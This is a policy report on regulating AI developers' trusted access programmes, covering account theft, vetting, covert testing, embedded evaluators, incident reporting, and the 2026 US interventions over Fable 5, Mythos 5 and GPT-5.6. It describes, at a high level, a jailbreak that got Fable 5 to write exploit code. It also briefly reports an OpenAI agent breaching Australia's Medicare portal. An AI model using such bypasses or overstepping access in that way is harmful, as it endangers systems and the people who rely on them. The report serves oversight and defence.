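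Since the developer cannot prevent every compromise, it should aim to detect each one quickly and limit the damage. If thieves use five accounts for three weeks each, which is how long criminals used the stolen Claude key, they have 105 days of use in total. Halving the number of thefts would reduce this to about 52 days, while detecting each theft within a day would reduce it to 5. A regulator should therefore ask how long past compromises lasted before asking how many there were, and should be suspicious of a large programme that reports none.

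Detecting a stolen account within a day may still be too slow for the most capable models. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in as little as 12 hours, and a thief could keep the attack after losing the account. The developer therefore also has to limit what a thief can do in the first few hours.

### Protecting the login

Phishing tricks someone into typing a password into a fake website. Phishing-resistant login uses a security key or a passkey, which proves the user's identity with a secret that never leaves the device. The proof works only on the genuine website, so a fake one collects nothing a thief can reuse.

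OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would require phishing-resistant login from 1 June for individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models. Organisations could instead attest that their own single sign-on system had phishing-resistant login. This is convenient for a large company that already has such a system, but an attestation is only the customer's word. An inspector could test it by asking a few users to sign in with only a password and checking that the system refuses them.

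Better login checks would not have prevented every case described here. A willing user can sign in and let somebody else use the session, and a software key like the one the criminals used for three weeks often works without anyone signing in. Anthropic's decision to stop allowing long-lived software keys for its Defense Access level from 15 December addresses the second problem, because a stolen key that expires in an hour is of little use.

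Attackers can also steal tokens, the temporary passes that systems usually issue after sign-in so that users don't have to sign in again for every request. In one break-in described by Anthropic, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also describes suspected Russian spies who got into email accounts by abusing genuine sign-in processes, a kind of attack that can work even when the victim uses the real website.

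Device binding makes a stolen token less useful by tying it to one computer. The computer must prove it holds a secret stored in its security chip, which a thief who copies the token to another machine cannot do. Device binding doesn't help if the thief controls the original computer, or if its owner lets a friend use it. It is also awkward for AI agents that run on rented servers, since a customer may create and delete dozens of them a day. The customer could give each server its own short-lived key and record which employee started it.

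### Limiting what a stolen account can do

A usage cap limits how many requests an account can make. Caps are weak against distillers who can open accounts freely. The 16 million requests in the February campaigns averaged only about 670 per fraudulent account, which would look like ordinary use. Caps work much better when every account must belong to a vetted person. Under a cap of 200 requests a day, a thief with one account would need about 750 days to send the 150,000 requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and more than 200 years to send all 16 million.

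A cap on requests does less to prevent hacking, because one request can keep an agent running for hours. The developer should therefore limit computing costs as well. The working attacks in the Firefox experiment each used about $1,000 of computing, so a thief limited to $100 a day would need about ten days to build something similar, though a better model might need less. Honest testers also do expensive work, often in short bursts, so the customer needs a quick way to raise the limit. A second person at the customer could approve the increase, which would give the developer a chance to ask what it is for.

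The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI suggests warning signs that caps alone would miss, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. It also recommends comparing activity across model developers, cloud companies and resellers, since distillers spread their requests among them and switch routes when one company blocks them. Developers can share the technical traces of a confirmed campaign without handing over their customers' questions.

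Network limits restrict where requests may come from. A developer can accept a bank's requests only from internet addresses that the bank has registered, so that a key stolen from the bank fails elsewhere. Staff who work from home then have to connect through the bank's network. An intruder already inside that network still passes the check, as does an employee who forwards requests for an outsider. When a restricted model is built into another company's product, every request arrives from that company's servers, so the developer learns little about who sent it. That company then has to check its own users.

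Vendor isolation means giving each contractor a separate environment that contains only what its work requires. A company hired to test one model should not be able to reach another, and the server should check permission on every request to a model, even if the model's address is secret. If Bloomberg's source was right that the group could reach several unreleased models, this separation was missing or failed in April. Anthropic's statement that the activity had not spread beyond the vendor suggests that the outer boundary held, but that boundary could not protect the restricted model, which was already inside it.

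Isolation is also less convenient for the developer, which has to set up each environment, give testers enough access to do useful work and remove the environment when the contract ends. If the developer has judged a model too dangerous to release, contractors should have to meet at least the same login, device and network rules as the customers. The developer can test the boundary before launch by giving an independent tester an ordinary contractor's account and asking them to try to reach a model that the contractor isn't meant to use.

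## Inspection, covert testing and incident reporting

A regulator can ask a developer how its trusted access programme works, read its records, visit its offices, try to break its safeguards, or apply for access under a false name. Each of these checks gives stronger evidence than the one before because it depends less on what the developer chooses to show.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

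| Check | What the outsider does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | Reads what the developer publishes or asks it questions | Anything the developer leaves out or doesn't know |
| Paper audit | Compares written procedures with a sample of records | False records, and procedures that staff follow but that don't work |
| On-site inspection | Watches staff, interviews them and searches the live systems | What staff do on other days, and faults in a method everyone accepts |
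| Live test of safeguards | Tries to defeat a control with the developer's knowledge | How the control performs when nobody expects a test |
| Covert application | Applies as an ordinary customer with a false identity or purpose | Everything after approval, such as an honest user who later turns to crime |

Anthropic lets a customer with Red Team Access add only members of the team named in the customer's application. Anyone can read that rule on Anthropic's website. An auditor would compare the customer's user list with its application. An inspector would look up which accounts used the model last month and ask staff how they handle requests to add people. In a live test, a customer would try to add an outsider with Anthropic's knowledge. In a covert test, the customer would try it without warning, so Anthropic's staff would treat it like any other request.

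A covert application can show that vetting fails, but not whether the developer's log is complete. Checking that requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power.

### What inspectors missed at Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores that it had tried to kill with radiation. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland tested a shipment and found live bacteria, PBS reported. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) later put the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors worldwide between 2004 and 2015. A Pentagon review in July 2015 had counted only 86 outside laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

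That review found that staff appeared to have followed their procedures correctly but that the procedures were inadequate, Inside Defense reported. The radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the steps to prevent contamination all had weaknesses. An auditor who compared Dugway's records with its written procedures could therefore have found nothing wrong. The Army's own investigation in December was harsher, and blamed senior managers for "a culture of complacency" in which staff did not always follow the rules. It also found too little evidence to name a single cause, and concluded that the shipments had not put the public at risk.

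Testing the product revealed much more. According to the review's figures, published by U.S. Forces Korea, four military laboratories had irradiated 149 batches since 2003 and reported them all as dead. Officials retested 33 batches from Dugway and found live anthrax in 17. An equally good test of five of those 33, picked at random, would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one live batch. Investigators were not sure that an earlier test would have worked as well, because the spores might have recovered in storage. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that Dugway was the military's largest producer of killed anthrax but did much less testing than other military laboratories.

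On paper, Dugway had plenty of oversight. The Federal Select Agent Program inspected the nine Defense Department organisations registered with it, and the armed services carried out inspections too. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (2016) found that different inspectors held the department's laboratories to different standards. Some inspections duplicated each other, while some laboratories were inspected irregularly or not at all. Inspectors sometimes lacked training or experience, and nobody had to check that a fault stayed fixed after a laboratory closed the case.

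The reporting system also missed cases in which laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how often this happened between 2003 and 2015, partly because the official reporting form had no question about it. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 10 incidents, and GAO found 11 more.

The Defense Department was slow to make changes. By March 2018 it reported that it had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations and was working on the other 17. GAO found that the department had no way to measure whether the changes worked. The Army had also moved some of Dugway's testing to another centre without clear rules to keep the testing independent of research.

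An inspector of a trusted access programme could make the same mistake by relying on records. The records might show that every applicant passed an identity check, but only a test with forged documents would show whether the check stops forgers. Inspectors should also check incident forms, because a developer whose form has no entry for "wrongly approved user" will probably report very few such cases.

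### Two covert tests

In 2007 GAO investigators tested how easily a criminal could obtain radioactive material for a "dirty bomb". They invented two companies and applied for a licence for each, one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the other from Maryland, which issues its own licences. The NRC sent a genuine licence within 28 days without visiting the company.

The licence limited how much material the company could buy, so the investigators altered their copy to remove the limit. Two suppliers then agreed to ship machines containing radioactive material, but GAO stopped before delivery. When Maryland officials said they would visit the company before issuing a licence, the investigators withdrew the application.

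An auditor would have found nothing wrong with the NRC's file, which contained a complete application and a properly issued licence. Maryland's planned visit was enough to stop the attempt, but visits can fail. GAO repeated the exercise with three more invented companies and reported in 2016 that one had obtained a licence even though officials had visited it.

The other test concerned companies that make DNA to order, many of which voluntarily check orders against the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and used simple methods to disguise the sequences. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped the fragments.

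The suppliers broke no law, because the federal rules don't cover such short sequences. The test showed that the screening failed against someone who made a modest effort to evade it. It did not show that 95% of attackers would succeed, because an attacker would also need the skill to assemble the pieces and produce a working virus. A survey asking the same 38 companies whether they screened their orders would have given a very different impression.

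### Whether anyone has tested an AI programme this way

Nobody appears to have published a covert test of how an AI developer vets its users. The closest evidence comes from accidents. In one, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's login, and in another, OpenAI approved users because of a technical fault. Such accidents show that access controls can fail, but not how often a determined impostor would succeed.

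Independent researchers have good reason not to test the process with false applications. Lying on an application breaks the developer's terms and may break the law, and a security firm caught doing it could lose access its business needs. The test therefore needs permission from the government or a senior person at the developer, who would keep it secret from the staff handling applications.

A useful test would include several kinds of impostor. One tester could apply through a dormant company with invented staff and client references, old enough to meet Anthropic's one-year rule for small security firms. A second could pose as an employee of a real hospital that had agreed to take part. A third could apply honestly, win approval and then hand the account to a stranger to see whether anyone noticed. Testers would stop once the developer granted access, or continue only against harmless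 targets.

A test of Anthropic's Specialized Access should be hidden from the government's reviewers too. The results should include how many genuine applicants the developer refused over the same period, because a developer could otherwise do well by refusing nearly everyone.

### How many records an inspector needs to read

Reading records at random can find misuse that nobody has reported, but only if the inspector reads enough of them. Suppose a share *p* of the records show misuse. The chance that one randomly chosen record is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* records are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad record, the chance that they are all clean must be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives:

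n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the inspector rounds the answer up.

| Share of records showing misuse | Records to read | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 2,500 hours |

Dividing 3 by the share of misuse an inspector wants to rule out gives roughly the number of random records to check. If 299 random records are all clean, the inspector has good evidence that misuse affects less than 1% of all records, though there may still be some.

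The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the records from a complete list. If the developer chooses them, the result means little. It also assumes that the inspector recognises misuse on sight, which is doubtful in security work. An inspector who recognises only half of it would need to check 598 records instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding misuse present in 1% of records.

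Reading requests at random is close to useless for finding very rare misuse. In the earlier example of five harmful requests in a million, an inspector would have to read about 600,000 requests, which would take roughly 50,000 hours. Monitoring software has to do most of the searching, and the inspector's time is better spent testing that software.

Sampling works better for approvals, because there are far fewer of them. If 20 of OpenAI's roughly 2,000 approvals of organisations were mistakes, an inspector who examined about 280 files would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one approval were a mistake, the inspector would need to examine 1,900 files for the same chance. Sampling can therefore detect careless vetting but will probably miss one well-prepared impostor.

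The same formula gives the number of fake applications a covert test needs. If a developer's check wrongly admits 20% of impostors, 14 fake applications have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If it admits 5%, the tester needs 59 for the same chance. Rejecting three fake applications is therefore very weak evidence that a programme's check works.

### Who checks AI developers now

CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testing bodies, concentrate on the models and their safeguards, and none of the published government tests covers how a developer vets its users. The NSA has a key role in the US government's voluntary testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

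Since September 2026, developers have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An outsider who receives only the finished model cannot see, for instance, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The same argument applies equally to vetting.

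Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

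OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of each assessor's work.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | User vetting in its announced scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, with limited redactions | Not named, though "practices" could include it |
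| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls | Two reports, with confidential details removed | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of models | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | One report, covering released models only | No |
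| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No |

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Accenture will test models and their safeguards, but again does not mention vetting, which is a serious omission for trusted access. A regulator could reasonably ask both developers to have someone examine a sample of approvals, and a firm of fraud investigators might do that better than AI researchers.

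### How independent the assessors are

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the arrangements fall well short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

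In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage someone from reporting that a manager had ignored a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments yet existed, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

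The agreements do give readers some protection. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, provided it has a fixed limit.

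In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. An official who had to defend a trusted access programme would need to see the evidence itself.

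Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed the social ties and the fact that it shares a building with some AI companies' staff. The objection about authority is the most important, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings. METR can still embarrass Anthropic publicly, but that is a weaker power than the power to suspend a programme.

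Information can also leak from assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspector who holds the names of every approved user, or lists of unrepaired flaws, should meet the same security rules as the developer.

### Duties to report incidents

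Assessors see only what happens while they are there, so regulators also need developers to report incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI and a New York law signed in December 2025 both require this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the 2025 code of practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it.

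| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from unauthorised access to weights or loss of control of a model, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, as signed | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
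| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These rules would miss much of what can go wrong with trusted access. California's provision on weights would require a developer to report their theft only if somebody died or was injured. The April leak of Mythos Preview probably would not have had to be reported either, since the outsiders reportedly used the model harmlessly and did not take the weights. The EU code comes closer to covering such a leak because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but a developer could argue that one borrowed login was not serious. Select-agent laboratories, by contrast, must report every loss immediately.

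In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

An AI agent caused the breach, not a vetted customer, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's vetting failed. But it shows two weaknesses in California's reporting rules. The deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that is slow to notice an incident can report it months later and still comply. Developers also report to California's authorities, which doesn't ensure that the affected country is told. California might not have required a report of the Medicare breach anyway, since nobody is known to have been physically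 hurt.

A regulator could require developers to report any confirmed outsider using a permissive variant within 24 hours. The report would state when the access began, when the developer noticed it and when it closed the account. Less serious events, such as stolen logins that nobody used, could go into a monthly count. Even if OpenAI's programme had 100 compromised accounts a year, as in the earlier illustration, it would file about two reports a week. The regulator should also protect developers that report promptly from automatic punishment, because a company that expects to lose its programme over one stolen password has a reason not to look for others.

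### RAND's models for enforcing AI security

A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors works only if someone can enforce it. Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared four ways to make AI developers improve their security.

| Approach | Who takes part | How someone checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports, government attempts to break in, and whistleblowers | A plan to fix the problem, penalties, suspension or public disclosure |
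| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws and incident reports | A plan to fix the problem, or loss of authorisation |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws and incident reports | A plan to fix the problem, loss of the certificate or public disclosure |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | No common check | No common penalty |

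RAND rated government enforcement best for security and compliance but worst for the burden on companies, and it rated self-regulation the opposite. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on interviews and on security rules in other industries, and nobody has yet tested the approaches on AI developers. The study also concerns developers' own security, so a regulator would have to add checks on vetting.

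Authorisation for federal use needs no new law, but it gives officials little power over a company that does not sell to the government. Industry certification could produce practical standards quickly, since developers know which controls work in practice. But certifiers would depend on the companies they certify, and a developer could withdraw from certification if the standard became too demanding.

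Government enforcement best suits permissive variants and models that a developer considers too dangerous to release. Few companies offer either, so the cost would fall on large developers that can afford it. In RAND's version, government specialists already try to break into a developer's systems. Extending those tests to include fake applications for access would be a small addition and would give the regulator evidence about vetting that no existing assessor has been asked to collect.

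## What happened when the US government intervened in 2026

No US agency inspects trusted access programmes in the way RAND proposed, but in June 2026 the government found two other ways to control them. The Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market within hours, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers the government had approved.

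### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order had been delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how compulsory its testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The resulting programme is voluntary. A developer can give officials up to 30 days of early access, ask them whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model, and work with them to choose the trusted partners. The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

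Section 3(c) of the White House order adds that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits only the part of the order about frontier models, and section 5 leaves agencies all the powers they already had by law. Those include the Commerce Department's power to require export licences, which it used ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

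On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. An administration official later said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imposing export controls on both models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that Anthropic would need a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or any foreign person inside it, and would face penalties if it did not comply. The controls also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and that night Anthropic switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

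Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. The reported terms of Lutnick's letter included no right of appeal like the one select-agent laboratories have.

### The jailbreak behind it

The government acted after Amazon's chief executive told officials that a researcher at the company had found a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's safeguards (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem.

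The official who spoke to Axios said the jailbroken model was Mythos. Anthropic and Reddie both identify it as Fable 5, which makes more sense because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around. A jailbreak of Fable 5, the public model, also matters more for trusted access because it bypasses vetting.

By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when given the same task. It also reports that all eight models Anthropic tested on writing the exploit succeeded, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

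If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. The results are Anthropic's own, but at least one prominent outsider agreed with the company's conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

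Officials had a broader worry that one bypass might be a sign of others. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

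Those are understandable reasons to want more testing, but they also apply to models other than Fable 5. Anthropic had never claimed its safeguards were perfect and doubted that any developer's could be. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A regulator who withdraws a model whenever someone finds a jailbreak would have to withdraw nearly every model, so the decision has to depend on what the jailbreak lets people do.

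### Deemed exports and the problem of nationality

The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States because export law can treat showing them controlled technology as an export to their home country (a "deemed export").

The idea fits blueprints better than hosted models. An engineer who has studied a blueprint can take the knowledge home, but a customer who uses Mythos 5 receives only answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Reddie argues that it is debatable whether existing law treats this access as an export. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied, and the department withdrew the controls while the question was still unsettled.

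The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Fable 5 users' email addresses and payment cards did not reveal their citizenship. Anthropic had approved every organisation that could use Mythos 5, but this did not establish the citizenship of each organisation's employees. If an approved American bank had 30 people on its security team, two of them foreign citizens, Anthropic might know all 30 names but still could not tell which two accounts to block.

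Anthropic would have needed each user's nationality and immigration status. Photo ID wouldn't necessarily have been enough, because many foreigners hold American driving licences. A foreign passport wouldn't have been enough either, since US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Trusted access programmes had little reason to collect nationality and immigration status, because they were trying to establish who users were and where they worked.

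With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could have asked each Mythos customer to certify which users were foreign and block them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A developer that records users' nationality when it approves them could obey a similar order without cutting off everyone else, and it need not use nationality to decide whom to approve.

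Shutting down both models also put pressure on the government, because every American customer lost them too. Reddie notes that the shutdown "may also serve a political purpose". Anthropic's practical explanation is still convincing, at least for the first few days.

### The approved list of 26 June

Two weeks of intense talks followed. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction.

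On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", the danger that they would reach people the United States wanted to keep them from. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to the organisations listed in Annex A of the letter, which included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

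The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Restrictions based on nationality had forced the shutdown, and Lutnick resolved this without requiring nationality checks. A French engineer at a listed bank could now use Mythos 5, which in practice was unavailable to an American at an unlisted bank. The government now based access on employer rather than citizenship, as developers already did.

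Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. A hospital on the list could therefore lose Mythos 5 overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic explained which safeguards had satisfied him. The list probably mattered a lot. Semafor had earlier reported that officials worried Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of American institutions addresses that concern but does nothing to prevent jailbreaks.

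The list was shorter than Glasswing's, but it was American and many of Anthropic's partners were foreign, so the missing firms had not necessarily failed a security check.

### How Fable 5 came back

Officials let Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, come back online first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense if the government was relying on knowing who the users were. It could name every organisation using Mythos 5, but anyone could use Fable 5, so Fable 5's safety depended on the filters that Amazon had got past.

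Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said the change covered deemed exports, so foreigners inside the United States could also use the models again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Commerce imposed the ban, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

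The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. The commitments, some of which Anthropic described as a continuation of earlier work, do not cover how it vets customers.

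The company also proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale like this would have helped on 12 June, when officials and the company had no agreed way to discuss how serious the finding was. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so officials should decide for themselves what score would lead them to act.

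When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations and wrote that it was still coordinating with the government about the others who had lost access. It continued to consult the government about customers for Mythos 5.1 in September, although the legal requirement had ended.

### GPT-5.6 and the first twenty customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model with "Mythos-like" capability.

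About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 returned. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

It is unclear who had the final say over the names on the list, so a company left off it would not have known whom to ask for a reason. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only informed officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance, and that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

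OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release but objected to making it permanent. It argued that government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad. The objection is fair, given that OpenAI was preparing to serve thousands of defenders. Officials who had to review every customer of a general-purpose model would either delay access or approve customers without checking them.

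CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. That day Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that he did not say what they were. Because nobody described the changes, other developers could learn little from them about how to pass a review. Altman wanted future reviews to be "understandable, fair and quick".

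The administration contradicted itself about whether it was approving models. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). About a week later, a White House official denied that OpenAI had received clearance, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

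| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Vetted organisations | The public | The public |
| Government action | Export controls | Export controls | Request to limit the release |
| Access while restricted | Nobody until 26 June, then over 100 US institutions | No customers | About 20 companies at first |
| Known steps before access widened | Talks and an approved list | New classifier, CAISI testing and commitments | CAISI testing and unnamed changes |
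| Outcome | Controls lifted 30 June, but access still limited | Worldwide return 1 July | General release 9 July |

### Which controls officials examined

Officials publicly focused on which organisations had access and how well the public models' safeguards worked. Much of the negotiation was private, so they may also have raised issues that neither they nor the companies disclosed.

| Feature of trusted access | Its known part in June and July |
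|---|---|
| List of approved organisations | Central to the release of Mythos 5 and the GPT-5.6 preview |
| Customers' foreign links | A reported concern about at least one Mythos partner |
| Safeguards on the public model | CAISI tested them for Fable 5, and it also tested GPT-5.6 |
| Users' nationality | Decisive on 12 June, waived for listed employers on 26 June and dropped on 30 June |
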